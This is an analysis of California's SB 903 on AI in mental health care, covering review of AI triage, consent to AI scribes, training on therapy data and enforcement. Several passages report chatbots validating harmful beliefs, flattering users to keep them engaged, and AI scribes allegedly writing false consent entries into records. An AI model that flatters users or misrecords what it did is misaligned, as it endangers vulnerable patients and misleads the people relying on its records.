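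The claim about ability depends on evidence. The small 2017 Woebot trial counts slightly against it, because students benefited even though no therapist took part in their conversations. But people had written Woebot's replies in advance, so every reply reflected human judgement, and the result does not carry over to a model that composes its own.

The Assembly privacy committee also cited a 2024 study of Wysa, in which users were three times more likely to complete therapy sessions if they used the app's AI tools between them. The study was a service evaluation among health care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who open an app between sessions may already be more committed to therapy, and completing sessions doesn't show that they got better. Still, it is the only study the committee cited of AI used alongside human therapists, the arrangement that the review rule would have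 regulated most closely.

The committee estimates that therapy chatbots are roughly half as effective as conventional cognitive behavioural therapy, but its footnote cites a March 2026 post on a blog called Build MVP Fast, not a trial or a systematic review. The figure may be about right, though the committee's paper gives no good reason to rely on it.

Another study suggests that human involvement can have a drawback. The Senate business committee cited a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues in which participants talked with "virtual humans", or animated characters. Participants who believed that a computer was running the character reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a human operator was. The experiment is much older than today's chatbots, but if the effect holds for them, a patient who knows that a therapist will read every message may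 leave out the thoughts the therapist most needs to see.

The first premise is therefore most convincing for diagnosis, treatment decisions and judgements about risk, and least convincing for structured exercises that help people with mild problems. SB 903 made little distinction between these uses. A clinic's chatbot without federal clearance would have needed review by a licensed professional both to coach a patient through a breathing exercise for panic disorder and to talk with a suicidal patient.

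### Whether chatbots fail in dangerous cases

A 2025 Stanford study gave the Senate privacy committee its most direct evidence of danger. It found that AI therapy chatbots may be less effective than human therapists and could contribute to "harmful stigma and dangerous responses". Stanford published its account that June, and developers have since replaced most of the models that chatbots used then. Newer models may handle a crisis better, but their progress in mathematics or programming does not show that they do. Finding out would require new tests of the products patients use now.

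Some risks come from how generative chatbots work, whichever model they use. Lyndsey Hipgrave and colleagues point out in a 2025 article, which the committee quotes at length, that these chatbots write a new response each time and can invent information. A clinic can test one thoroughly and still not know what it will tell the next patient. Scripted apps are more predictable. Senate business committee staff thought an app was unlikely to say anything dangerous if licensed professionals had assessed its replies, but they added that such apps do not always recognise a crisis. Checking replies in advance therefore helps prevent harmful advice but does not help an app notice signs of danger.

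Assembly staff cited a survey in which over 90 percent of psychiatrists and counsellors feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal and, among people in crisis, delusions or self-harm. Half of the psychiatrists and more than 70 percent of the counsellors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall. The survey measured professional opinion, not injuries to patients, and some respondents may see chatbots as competitors.

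In a 2025 study that the same staff cited, nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most of those users found it helpful. This is also limited evidence of safety, because people may like a chatbot that agrees with a false and harmful belief. Joy Alafia of the marriage and family therapists' association warned in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that AI can worsen psychotic episodes or offer validation instead of guidance. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that chatbot companies depend on maximising engagement, including through praise and agreement.

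The evidence of danger fits the review rule poorly. Sewell Setzer, the Texas teenager and Adam Raine all used consumer products, and nothing in the committees' accounts suggests that a clinic supplied them. SB 903's review rule most clearly covered clinics, hospitals and insurers, and may not have covered a general assistant used at home. The worst alleged failures therefore support the advertising ban, or a safety standard for consumer chatbots, more than review of a hospital's intake software.

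The public evidence on AI tools used inside health care is mainly testimony. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser Permanente therapist and a member of the union that co-sponsored the bill, said in a May press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that staff had "already seen cases where AI is recommending the wrong type of treatment". In that statement, she did not name the tool, give the number of cases or say whether any patient was harmed.

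### Whether a reviewer would catch the failures

Marcucci-Morris's account somewhat supports the third premise, since therapists evidently noticed the wrong recommendations. But the errors therapists notice cannot show how many others they miss.

How well human review works probably depends on what the reviewer knows besides the AI's output. Senate business committee staff described AI scribes, which listen to a session and draft a note for the therapist to check, edit and sign. The therapist can compare the draft with her own memory of the session. But a psychologist who approves an intake bot's ranking of people she has never met can check it only against their answers.

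The sponsors' central argument was that AI cannot reliably identify "subtle cues that experienced clinicians are trained to detect", and Padilla's office gave tone and eye contact as examples. A professional who reads a typed conversation cannot hear the patient's tone or make eye contact either, though she may still interpret the words better than software does. SB 903 did not require her to speak to the patient, so it could have put her in charge of a decision without giving her access to such cues.

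People who supervise a usually reliable machine also tend to accept its answers too readily. Researchers have documented this automation bias in medicine and aviation. Greater accuracy can make it worse. If an intake bot makes one serious error in every 200 rankings, the psychologist approves 199 sound rankings for each bad one, and nothing flags the bad one. SB 903 did not require her to assess some patients before seeing the bot's answer, or a second professional to recheck a sample, though either requirement could reduce the problem.

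Reviewers may also lack the right training. Padilla's office cited a survey in which 80 percent of American Psychiatric Association members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. The office presented this as a reason for the bill, but it is also a reason to doubt that the same professionals would check AI well. The bill did not require reviewers to have any training in AI, and it let supervised trainees act as reviewers.

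In April the Medical Board of California asked for any studies of the similar Illinois law and questioned whether enough time had passed to judge its effects. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis cites no such study. To test the premise directly, researchers could give therapists a set of cases with AI recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, record how long each review took, and compare the therapists' decisions with those of therapists working without AI and those of the AI alone. The results could count against review, because professionals can overrule a correct recommendation as well as approve a wrong one.

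Review can still be useful when a therapist checks a draft treatment plan for a patient she knows, because she has both the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes. There is much less reason to expect review to catch mistakes when one professional approves a long list of decisions about people she has never met, which is how a busy hospital would probably have complied with the triage rule.

### Delay, access and workload

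Opponents' main practical objection was that review would slow triage. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote to an Assembly committee in June that providers already use AI to sort incoming patients, which frees clinicians for more serious cases. It argued that returning to the old procedures would be difficult and costly. Teladoc Health had told the Senate business committee that such onboarding systems had been in use for years.

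Neither ATA Action's letter nor the one that the California Medical Association and California Hospital Association sent on the same day gives a figure for the delay or the cost. Both depend on how long each review takes. At a hospital with 200 new patients a day, a two-minute review of each ranking would take six hours and 40 minutes of professional time. A ten-second review would take 33 minutes but allow very little scrutiny. The bill set no minimum review time, so hospitals could have limited the delay by keeping reviews short, at the expense of much of the protection.

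The union replied that safeguards were most urgent in triage. Benjamin Eichert, its director of public policy, told CalMatters that AI had spread fastest in intake and screening, and that many provider groups were already advertising it. The union's complaint against Kaiser concerns an online questionnaire for patients who think they may have anxiety or depression. According to the complaint, the tool produces care recommendations instantly, too fast for a licensed professional to have read the answers. The speed is good evidence that nobody reviews each case, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are wrong, because a clinician could have approved the scoring rules beforehand.

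The two sides were closer on triage than their public statements suggest. ATA Action, which opposed the bill, wanted legislators to delete the triage provisions, but it offered compromise wording under which AI could determine how urgently a patient needs care only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". This wording was narrower than the enrolled text because it would still have let AI judge the clinical nature of a patient's problem and the right level of care without review.

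TechNet and the Chamber told the Senate business committee that the April text would "reduce access to care". Where therapists are scarce, people who can't use an unreviewed AI tool may face a long wait or get no care, rather than get a better assessment. This objection is strongest for live conversations with a clinic's chatbot at night, when no reviewer is available. It is weaker for paperwork, which also takes up therapists' time but which the bill let AI handle.

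The sponsors disputed that the bill would restrict access. The California Psychological Association and the marriage and family therapists' association wrote that it did not prohibit AI but kept "a human in the loop". Le Ondra Clark Harvey, chief executive of the California Behavioral Health Association, said it balanced consumer protection with wider access to tools that assist trained professionals. Her statement deserves some weight because the association's members are agencies that would have had to do the reviewing. Treatment providers such as Pacific Clinics and Tarzana Treatment Centers also supported the bill, but hospitals, which have larger intake systems, opposed it.

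The hospital and doctor associations also complained about workload in April, warning that rules on the "disclosure, documentation, or validation of AI tools" could take time from patients and contribute to burnout. The April text required documented consent to recording, and review of diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not require clinicians to validate the tools. In their June letter, the associations dropped the point about burnout, thanked Padilla for several changes, and concentrated on screening and scheduling.

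Teladoc and ATA Action also warned that the bill, which at the time prohibited AI from detecting emotions or mental states, would stop software from recognising suicidal thoughts and directing the patient to help. Teladoc added that SB 243 effectively requires chatbots to do this. The bill did conflict with SB 243 for a clinic's chatbot that is also a companion chatbot, since SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis service whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

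The later amendments reduced this conflict but did not remove it. They allowed AI to detect mental states with review by a licensed professional, and to advise someone who expressed serious concerns to speak to one. But they did not mention crisis lines, whose staff may not be licensed. A court would probably have avoided the conflict by treating a referral after an explicit statement as a response to the patient's words, not as detection of a mental state. Adding crisis-line referrals to the list of permitted uses would have settled the matter.

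### Which objections the amendments answered

Padilla accepted changes on most of the points opponents raised about clinical tools. The table pairs each objection with the amendment that came closest to meeting it. The committee papers do not always give the reason for a change in wording, so some pairings are inferences from content and timing.

| Objection | Closest amendment in 2026 | What remained |
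|---|---|---|
| The bill took no account of tools with FDA clearance | 8 June: exemption for cleared tools; 2 July: narrowed to therapeutic conversation | Review of a cleared tool's diagnoses and triage |
| The bill would prevent research | 8 June: exemption for academic and nonprofit research | Companies' own trials |
| Guided journals and similar aids would count as therapy | 8 June: narrower definition of therapeutic communication | Review of aids that treat a disorder or concern |
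| AI could not detect suicidal patients | 2 July: detection allowed with review | Possible delay before an alert |
| AI could not assist with triage | 2 July: triage allowed with review | Approval of each decision, on the likelier reading |
| Screening and scheduling tools would be restricted | 21 August: scoring questionnaires and booking appointments allowed without review | Review before AI ranks or directs patients |

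Critics raised one objection to every version of the bill. TechNet, the Chamber and ATA Action wanted clinicians to decide for themselves how to use AI, within their licences and the ordinary standard of care. The July amendment moved toward this by replacing outright bans with conditions, but it still required approval even where a therapist judged that a tool could safely work alone. The sponsors could not have left that decision to therapists without giving up the approval requirement.

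It is unclear how much opposition the last amendments removed. The Senate's final analyses list seven opponents, but according to CalMatters' copy, staff last verified the list on 11 August, ten days before legislators allowed questionnaires and scheduling without review. The Assembly's last floor analysis repeats a complaint from TechNet and the Chamber that the bill "prohibits or severely limits" beneficial uses of AI. They had made that complaint in the same words in April, when the bill still banned several acts that the enrolled text allowed with review.

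## Consent to recording and the use of patient data

Taking notes is the most common use of AI among psychiatrists. In a survey that the Assembly privacy committee cited in July, over a quarter of American Psychiatric Association members used AI for this. To produce a draft note, an AI scribe typically records the whole session and sends the audio to the vendor's servers. SB 903 would have allowed this only if the patient had agreed. Earlier laws already restricted the recording and what could happen to it afterwards.

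### What the patient had to know and agree to

Section 4989.83(b) would have required consent before anyone used AI to record or transcribe psychotherapeutic communication, a therapy session, or triage or screening. Before consent was given, the patient would have had to be told, aloud or in writing, that AI would be used this way and for what specific purpose. Either the patient or a legally authorised representative, such as a child's parent, could have consented.

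The enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, defines consent as "a clear, explicit affirmative act" that communicates "express, informed, and voluntary agreement". A spoken yes was enough if someone documented it in the record, and the patient could withdraw it later. Three things did not count as consent:

- accepting general terms of use, or a similar document, that describes AI alongside information unrelated to the privacy of medical information
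- hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of digital content
- an agreement that someone obtained through deception

The rule on general terms would have stopped a clinic from putting a sentence about AI into a form about cancellation fees, but arguably not into a long medical privacy form, because everything else in that form would relate to medical privacy. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, the April version also required the agreement to be "freely given" and "specific". The word "specific" would have made a long form harder to defend, but the June version left it out.

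The California Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted written consent, which would have given its investigators a record to check if a patient later complained. Padilla told the Assembly privacy committee that the bill required "clear written disclosure", but the text allowed a therapist to handle both disclosure and consent orally.

SB 903's operative text would have required a patient's consent to record or transcribe triage, but not to use AI to triage or screen the patient. The official digest at the front of the bill suggests that AI triage and screening needed consent too. A therapist who typed up her own notes and used AI to tidy them would not have needed consent. The board had received a complaint about a therapist who used AI to write notes after the client had refused. SB 903 would have helped that client if the AI had recorded or transcribed the session, but not if it had worked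 only from the therapist's notes.

The bill was less clear about whether written questionnaires required consent. A hospital that uses a bot to save a patient's answers about depression is arguably using AI to record a screening. But the bill's exception for standard questionnaires would have let AI collect the responses, so the hospital could have argued that it did not need consent.

Under section 4989.83(c), patients who refused consent would not have given up "any of their rights to care". This would have protected only rights that patients already had. Members of a health plan are entitled to the care it covers, so the plan could not have made recording a condition of that care. But someone looking for a private therapist usually has no right to treatment by any particular one, so a therapist who relied on an AI scribe might still have been able to turn away a new client who objected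 to it.

### What the recording law already requires

California already prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632*, the rule applies to companies as well as individuals, and breaking it carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both. Anyone recorded unlawfully can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. A therapist who secretly switches on an AI scribe during a session is therefore already breaking the law.

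However, section 632 does not require anyone to mention AI or explain what the recording is for. It also does not define consent, so someone could argue that a patient agreed by signing a general form or continuing to talk. The section does not protect a conversation if the people in it "may reasonably expect" that someone may overhear or record it.

Suppose a man calls his insurer's mental health line and hears that the company may record calls. If he stays on the line, he can hardly claim that he did not expect a recording, so section 632 probably allows it. Under SB 903, if AI recorded or transcribed the call to assess how urgently he needed therapy, the insurer would have had to tell him so and get his explicit consent, and staying on the line would not have counted because it is not a clear affirmative act.

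SB 903 covered transcription separately from recording. A client might agree to a recording so that a trainee's supervisor can listen to it. If the clinic later runs that recording through an AI transcription tool, section 632 may not apply, because the clinic is not clearly recording anything new. SB 903 would have required the client's consent to the AI transcription.

The older law, section 632, is broader in other respects because it covers confidential conversations on any subject and protects everyone who takes part. If a patient's sister joins a session, it requires her consent to the recording as well as the patient's. SB 903 would have required only the patient's consent, but section 632 would still have applied.

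Courts have not settled how California's recording and wiretapping laws apply to AI vendors. In August 2025 a federal judge, Susan Illston, let claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant answers restaurants' phones, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). To decide whether ConverseNow was an outsider to the call under the wiretapping section, she looked at whether it was capable of using the call for its own purposes. Under her test, a scribe vendor that can use therapy sessions to improve its product might also be an outsider. But this was an early ruling about a pizza order, and other judges may instead treat a vendor as an extension of the business that uses it, like a tape recorder.

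### Medical confidentiality and mental health apps

The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) restricts what health care providers, health plans and their contractors may do with medical information they hold. They generally may not disclose it without the patient's authorisation, and they must store it in a way that keeps it confidential. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over AI scribes, cites the section that lets patients recover $1,000 for a negligent release of their information without proving harm.

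Records of outpatient psychotherapy have additional protection. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, even someone otherwise legally allowed to receive them must submit a signed written request. In it, the requester must state what information they want and how long they will keep it, and commit to destroying it afterwards.

The CMIA does not require a therapist to tell patients that she uses AI. One exception lets providers pass information to companies that process medical data for them, if those companies keep it confidential. A therapist may therefore be able to send a session's audio to a scribe vendor without a separate authorisation under the CMIA, though she still needs consent to record. SB 903 would at least have required her to tell the patient that AI was involved.

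AB 2089, a 2022 law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, extended the CMIA to mental health apps and websites. It covers a service that collects information about a user's diagnosed or inferred mental health or substance use disorder, markets itself as facilitating mental health services, and uses the information for that purpose. The law treats a business that offers such a service as a health care provider. An app marketed as helping people manage depression must therefore keep what they disclose confidential, even if the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not apply to it.

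AB 2089's coverage depends on how a company markets its product, as SB 903's advertising ban would have. A general assistant or character app probably falls outside AB 2089 if the company does not present it as a mental health service, however much users confide in it. SB 903 could therefore have had an unintended effect, because a company that responded to the advertising ban by removing every reference to mental health might also have escaped the CMIA. A company that only replaced "therapy" with "mental health support" probably would not have, because AB 2089 covers mental health services in general.

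SB 903's consent rule would have added little for people who use such apps on their own. It applied to therapy sessions, triage and psychotherapeutic communication, but covered the last only in a clinical or professional setting.

Other privacy law already covers some of what happens online before treatment begins. In its 2025 *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a suit proceed against Therapymatch, which runs a platform for finding therapists. The plaintiff alleges that the platform allowed unauthorised interception of information users provided. SB 903's consent rule might not have covered this, because searching for a therapist is not a session.

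### Whether the bill restricted training on therapy data

Section 4989.85 required any use of AI in psychotherapy records to comply with the CMIA. It also barred companies from sharing, selling or storing "any data obtained from psychotherapy", or training their models on it, but only if they did so "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law".

Those last words removed nearly all of the second sentence's effect. SB 903 would have forbidden a company to train its model on a patient's sessions only if another law already forbade it. In a May press release, Senator Steve Padilla's office said that the bill would "require confidentiality of therapy records", which was accurate, but the CMIA already required it.

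The April version had no such qualification, according to both Senate committees that analysed it. It prohibited companies from sharing, selling, storing or training on therapy data. This would have been a major change, but it was unworkable as written, because a clinic that is a company has to store its patients' records and often has to share them with an insurer or another doctor. The June amendments added the qualification, according to the digests that CalMatters reproduces. Legislators could have solved the problem more narrowly by allowing storage and sharing for treatment and payment while keeping the ban on training.

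Existing law partly restricts training on patient data. The CMIA forbids providers to use identifiable medical information for purposes unnecessary to the patient's care unless the patient expressly authorises it or an exception applies. A clinic that wanted to build a commercial chatbot from its patients' transcripts would probably need their authorisation. But the CMIA protects only information that can identify a patient, so a company that properly removes names and other identifying details can generally train on what remains. Companies can also generally train on conversations from products that neither the CMIA nor AB 2089 covers, although general consumer privacy law may still apply. SB 903 would not have changed the law in either case.

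Section 4989.85 would still have had some useful legal effect, though much less than a ban on training. A company that broke a privacy law in handling therapy data would also have broken SB 903, so the health licensing boards could have acted against it. The section's first sentence might also have applied the CMIA to scribe vendors that could otherwise argue that it did not bind them.

### A therapist's note-taking tool

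Suppose Elena, a therapist in private practice in Oakland, treats Sam for panic attacks. She uses a tool on her phone that records each session and drafts a progress note. The table shows how the law applies to what she and the tool's vendor might do.

| What happens | Existing law | With SB 903 |
|---|---|---|
| She records Sam without telling him | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Sam signs general terms that mention AI among the fees and cancellation rules | Arguably enough | Not consent |
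| She asks to record "for my notes" and he agrees, but she does not mention AI | Probably enough | Not enough |
| She explains that AI will record the session to draft a note, he agrees, and she documents it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sam refuses | She may not record him | She may not record him, and he keeps his rights to care |
| After the session, she dictates her own summary and AI turns it into a note | Allowed without his consent if the summary stays confidential | No change |
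| The vendor trains a model on recordings that identify Sam | Probably needs his authorisation | No change |
| The vendor trains a model on transcripts with all identifying details removed | Generally allowed | No change |

For a careful therapist, SB 903 would have added about a minute of conversation and a line in the record. It would have mattered most where a patient had agreed to be recorded without realising that software would process the recording. AB 3030's disclaimer does not address this problem because it covers AI-generated messages to patients, not recordings of them.

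The bill would not have required Elena to tell Sam where the vendor keeps the audio, for how long, or who can listen to it. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente have raised these questions about Abridge, the AI scribe that Kaiser began introducing in 2024. They must get patients' consent before using it, but the consent process does not cover storage or access, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). This is partly because the therapists do not know the answers. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Kaiser therapist who campaigned for SB 903, summarised management's response as "We are compliant. That's it." An executive at Kaiser's medical group said in a press release that the group had adopted Abridge after careful review and testing, and that patients and doctors had received it well.

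A patient could have argued that consent is not "informed" without details about storage and access, but SB 903 did not include these in its list of what the patient had to be told. The bill also gave patients, but not therapists, a right to refuse. Marcucci-Morris told the reporter that managers often recommend Abridge to therapists who have fallen behind on paperwork and face discipline, which she called coercive.

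### Lawsuits over recorded medical visits

On 8 April 2026 three patients filed a proposed class action in federal court against two California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. They allege that Abridge recorded their appointments and sent the audio outside the clinic without clear notice or valid consent. They are suing under section 632, the CMIA and federal wiretapping law, among other laws. They also allege that people outside the health systems may have access to recordings for purposes such as "model improvement". They make this last allegation on "information and belief", meaning they think it is true but do not yet have direct proof. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on any of these claims.

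If the patients are right that nobody asked for their consent, existing law already gives them a strong case. SB 903's definition of consent would have mattered more if the health systems had answered that patients agreed by signing general paperwork. But the definition would have applied only to mental health care, so it would have covered a recorded visit in which a family doctor treated depression but not one about a sprained ankle.

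*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, by Van Alstin, describes a similar allegation about training in a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which also uses Abridge. The hospital allegedly let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve Abridge's products. If a California clinic did the same with therapy sessions, whether it violated section 4989.85 would again have depended on whether some other law forbade it.

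Patients sued another California system, Sharp HealthCare, some months before the Sutter case, and that suit was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered both. Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission, so the outcome of the suits may depend largely on whether clinicians used it.

In the Sharp case and a similar one, *Stewart v. Kurien*, the patients claim that AI-generated notes falsely stated that they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it (Holland & Knight, 2026). SB 903 would have required someone to document consent in the record, but an AI scribe could have written that entry too. The Board of Behavioral Sciences recommended a signed form, which the software would have been much less likely to produce by mistake.

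## Who could enforce the rules and against whom

Like AB 489, SB 903 would have relied on the state's licensing boards for enforcement, whereas SB 243 relies mainly on lawsuits by users. SB 903 would not have given patients a right to claim damages. The patients suing over recorded visits rely on older privacy laws that let individuals do so.

| | SB 243 | AB 489 | SB 903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | A person whom a violation injures | The appropriate licensing board or enforcement agency | The appropriate licensing board or enforcement agency |
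| Against whom | Operators of companion chatbots | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI system | Any individual, corporation or entity that breaks the rules |
| Main remedy | Damages | Court orders to stop, and other existing remedies | Court orders to stop, and other existing remedies |
| Amount set by the law | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None | None |

### Lawsuits by users under SB 243

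Section 22605 lets a person sue if they suffer "injury in fact" because an operator broke SB 243. Someone who loses $300 because of a single violation can claim $1,000, and someone left with a $50,000 hospital bill can claim the full amount. The law does not specify how to count violations, so if an operator fails for a month to remind a 14-year-old to take breaks, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or dozens.

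The user must connect the injury to a duty in SB 243. If the woman in Fresno tells the "Psychologist" character that she wants to die, it doesn't refer her to a crisis line, and she then harms herself, she could sue over the missing referral. She would struggle to sue over the operator's failure to publish its protocol, because she would have to show how that failure hurt her. She could not use SB 243 to sue over bad advice about her depression, because the law sets no standard for advice.

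### The boards' powers under AB 489

A board can seek an injunction, a court order to stop, against a company that develops or deploys an AI system under section 125.5 of the Business and Professions Code. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' May analysis of SB 903, the board first needs approval from the Director of Consumer Affairs, who heads the department that includes most of the licensing boards. It then petitions the superior court in the county where someone has broken the law or is about to. The board has to persuade a judge, but it does not have to wait until a patient is harmed.

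AB 489 counts each use of a prohibited term as a separate violation but sets no fine. The number of violations matters little for an injunction, because one order can stop a chatbot from introducing itself as a psychologist, whether it has done so to one person or 10,000. The number matters much more if a public prosecutor sues under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general law against unlawful and unfair business practices, which allows a penalty for each violation.

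### What SB 903 kept and what it dropped

SB 903's enforcement provision, section 4989.86, closely followed AB 489. It gave jurisdiction over violations to the "appropriate" health licensing board or enforcement agency, allowed injunctions under section 125.5, and preserved any other remedy those bodies already had. It also let the boards adopt regulations. The last subdivision, which legislators added on 21 August, required the Director of Consumer Affairs or a designee to choose the board or agency if jurisdiction was unclear.

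The enrolled text gave patients and users no new right to sue. They might still have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers people who have lost money through an unlawful business practice. Courts can generally order a business to stop the practice and return the money under that law, but not to pay damages for distress or injury.

The January text, in the California Senate's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2026), had a stronger enforcement procedure. The Department of Consumer Affairs could investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected violation". If it found a violation, it would send written notice of the proposed penalty, and the accused person or company could ask for a hearing. The department could then impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Payment would be due within 60 days,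 and the department could enforce its order like a court judgment.

This procedure was suited to software companies because it did not depend on a licence. It also let the department impose a penalty without first going to court. The April amendments removed the procedure and gave enforcement to the boards. The reason is unclear, though legislators may have wanted SB 903 to match AB 489.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for May praised the bill for confirming each board's authority over "violations committed by their licensees", but the bill's text covered violations by anyone.

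### Why the digest mentioned crimes

Little in the text of SB 903 suggests that a therapist who let AI write a diagnosis without review would have committed a crime. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the official digest of the enrolled bill, which states that the bill would have imposed costs on local government "by expanding the scope of existing crimes".

The statement about crimes is there because of a budget rule. California's constitution requires the state to reimburse local governments for costs that a new state law imposes on them, unless the costs arise because the law creates or redefines a crime. Section 2 of SB 903 used this exception. The January digest listed no such costs. The statement first appears in the April digest, according to the versions that CalMatters reproduces.

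The digest describes two groups of existing crimes. The first is violating the licensing acts for family therapists, educational psychologists, clinical social workers and professional clinical counsellors. The second is violating the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act's rules on releasing psychotherapy information, if the violation causes a patient financial loss or personal injury.

However, SB 903 would have created a separate chapter of the code, outside all four licensing acts, and that chapter contained no criminal penalty. Its clearest link to a crime was section 4989.85, which applied the confidentiality law to the use of AI in therapy records, so a harmful leak of those records might have led to a prosecution. Failing to review a diagnosis would not clearly have been a crime, and the digest could not make it one because it only summarises the bill.

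### How a licensing board could act against a software company

A therapist who ignores her board may lose her licence, but a software company has no licence to lose.

The Medical Board of California's strongest power against a software company would have been to ask a court for an injunction, which can bind a company whether or not it holds a licence. The board expected its ordinary costs under SB 903 to be "minor and absorbable" but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction.

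Citations are a cheaper way to enforce the rules. The executive officer of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences can order a person to stop practising without a licence and fine them up to $5,000. If a board has probable cause to believe that someone is advertising professional services without a licence, it can order them to stop and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. This second power was plainly designed for an earlier kind of advertising. Both powers depend on the older licensing statutes, so a company could argue that they do not apply to what its software does. A $5,000 fine would also mean little to a large AI developer.

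A board could also discipline any licensed professional who took part in the violation, such as a psychologist who co-founded the company. This could have had the perverse effect of making a start-up that involved clinicians in its product easier to punish than one that involved none.

The Attorney General or a local prosecutor might have been better placed to act. The Attorney General's 2025 advisory warned that using AI to make treatment decisions may also break the Unfair Competition Law, according to the staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *Agenda* (2026). A breach of SB 903 would have given prosecutors a more specific violation to cite. But the bill did not name the Attorney General or local prosecutors, and it did not define "enforcement agency."

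The boards' other problem was deciding which of them should handle a case. The Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that if a chatbot treated depression without claiming to belong to any profession, the case could fall to the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology, the Board of Registered Nursing or itself. The August amendment would have let the Director choose the board. The Director would also have had to approve any petition for an injunction.

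The amendment provided no money and did not settle who would oversee employers, which the board had also called unclear. Some employers, such as hospitals, are regulated by other state departments, and the Director of Consumer Affairs probably could not have given those departments a case.

The cost estimates suggest the boards were preparing mostly for complaints about therapists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences expected complaints about its licensees to rise by 5 percent, or 150 a year, and asked for one half-time analyst. That is roughly seven working hours per complaint, which may be enough to check a therapist's records but not to build a case against an AI company. The board could not fully estimate the cost of cases involving employers or unclear jurisdiction. The Senate Appropriations Committee called the overall cost to the boards "unknown, potentially significant", and said writing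 regulations could bring one-off costs.

The complaints the board had already received were also about therapists. It described three from the past year, including one about a therapist who accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool. Clients know which therapist they saw and can look up who licenses her, but someone unhappy with a chatbot may not think to complain to a licensing board.

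The boards took different positions on the bill. In April, the California Board of Psychology listed SB 903 among the bills it actively supported. The Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted amendments, and the Medical Board stayed neutral. In May, the Medical Board's staff gave it the option of asking legislators to remove physicians from the bill, which would have exempted psychiatrists.

### Dividing responsibility between therapist and employer

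Many therapists do not choose the software they use. Each version of SB 903 dealt with this differently.

| Version in 2026 | The licensed professional | The employer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Fully responsible for the system's interactions, outputs and use of data | Not mentioned |
| 7 April | Responsible for clinically appropriate use, and for legal compliance if the employer had not chosen the tool | Responsible for compliance if it required or authorised the tool |
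| 2 July | Always responsible for clinically appropriate and lawful use, including by people under their supervision | Same as April |
| 21 August | Same as July, with protection if the employer required a faulty tool | Same as April |

The Assembly privacy committee said the July change was meant to make everyone responsible for their own conduct and for the people they supervise. But under that change, a therapist whose employer required her to use an unlawful tool could have broken the law by using it.

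The August amendment added section 4989.84(c)(2) to protect her. A board could not have disciplined her under SB 903 if three conditions were met:

- the violation resulted "solely" from some element of the tool, such as a feature or setting
- that element was outside her control
- her employer, or an organisation that had contracted with her, "expressly or effectively" required her to use the tool

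The word "effectively" matters because employers can pressure workers without giving an order, as Marcucci-Morris said Kaiser managers did with Abridge. A therapist in that position could have argued that she had no real choice.

Under section 4989.84(d), the employer had to ensure that any tool it required or authorised was "deployed in compliance" with the bill, and direct its professionals to use the tool lawfully. A clinic was therefore responsible for how a tool was deployed even if it only offered the tool as an option, but a therapist who chose to use that tool could not claim the bill's protection for therapists.

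### A clinic, a therapist and a vendor

Suppose a company runs a clinic in Bakersfield and requires its therapists to use an AI tool that drafts treatment plans. The tool sends each plan to the patient and the therapist at the same time, and neither the clinic nor its therapists can change this. Priya, a licensed clinical social worker at the clinic, treats Luis, who has panic attacks. The tool sends him a plan advising him to avoid any place where he has had an attack. He stops going to work, and his condition gets worse.

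The tool generated a treatment plan without licensed review, which SB 903 would have prohibited. The bill would have protected Priya, because the fault was in a required tool that she could not change, and held the clinic responsible for deploying it. The Board of Behavioral Sciences could have sought an injunction against the clinic, but its fines for unlicensed practice would not obviously have applied, since Priya has a licence. If a licensed therapist had supervised Priya, the board could also have asked whether the supervisor had met the duty to ensure lawful use.

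The vendor's position is less certain. The provisions that divided responsibility did not mention vendors, but the review rule covered any company that "allowed" AI to produce a treatment plan without approval. The vendor could have replied that the clinic decides how to use the product, but that argument would have been weak here because the vendor gave the clinic no way to hold a plan back. It would have been much stronger if the clinic had switched off an approval step.

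Luis could have complained to the board, but SB 903 would not have given him a right to sue. He could still have sued the clinic for negligence under existing law and cited the bill's review rule as evidence of what a careful clinic should do.

Small changes to the facts would have altered Priya's position.

| Change | Would Priya have been protected? |
|---|---|
| The clinic allows the tool but does not require it | No |
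| Her manager warns that she will face discipline if she keeps writing plans by hand | Probably, because the clinic has effectively required the tool |
| The tool can hold plans for approval, and she turns that setting off | No |
| The tool holds Luis's plan, and she approves it without reading it | No |

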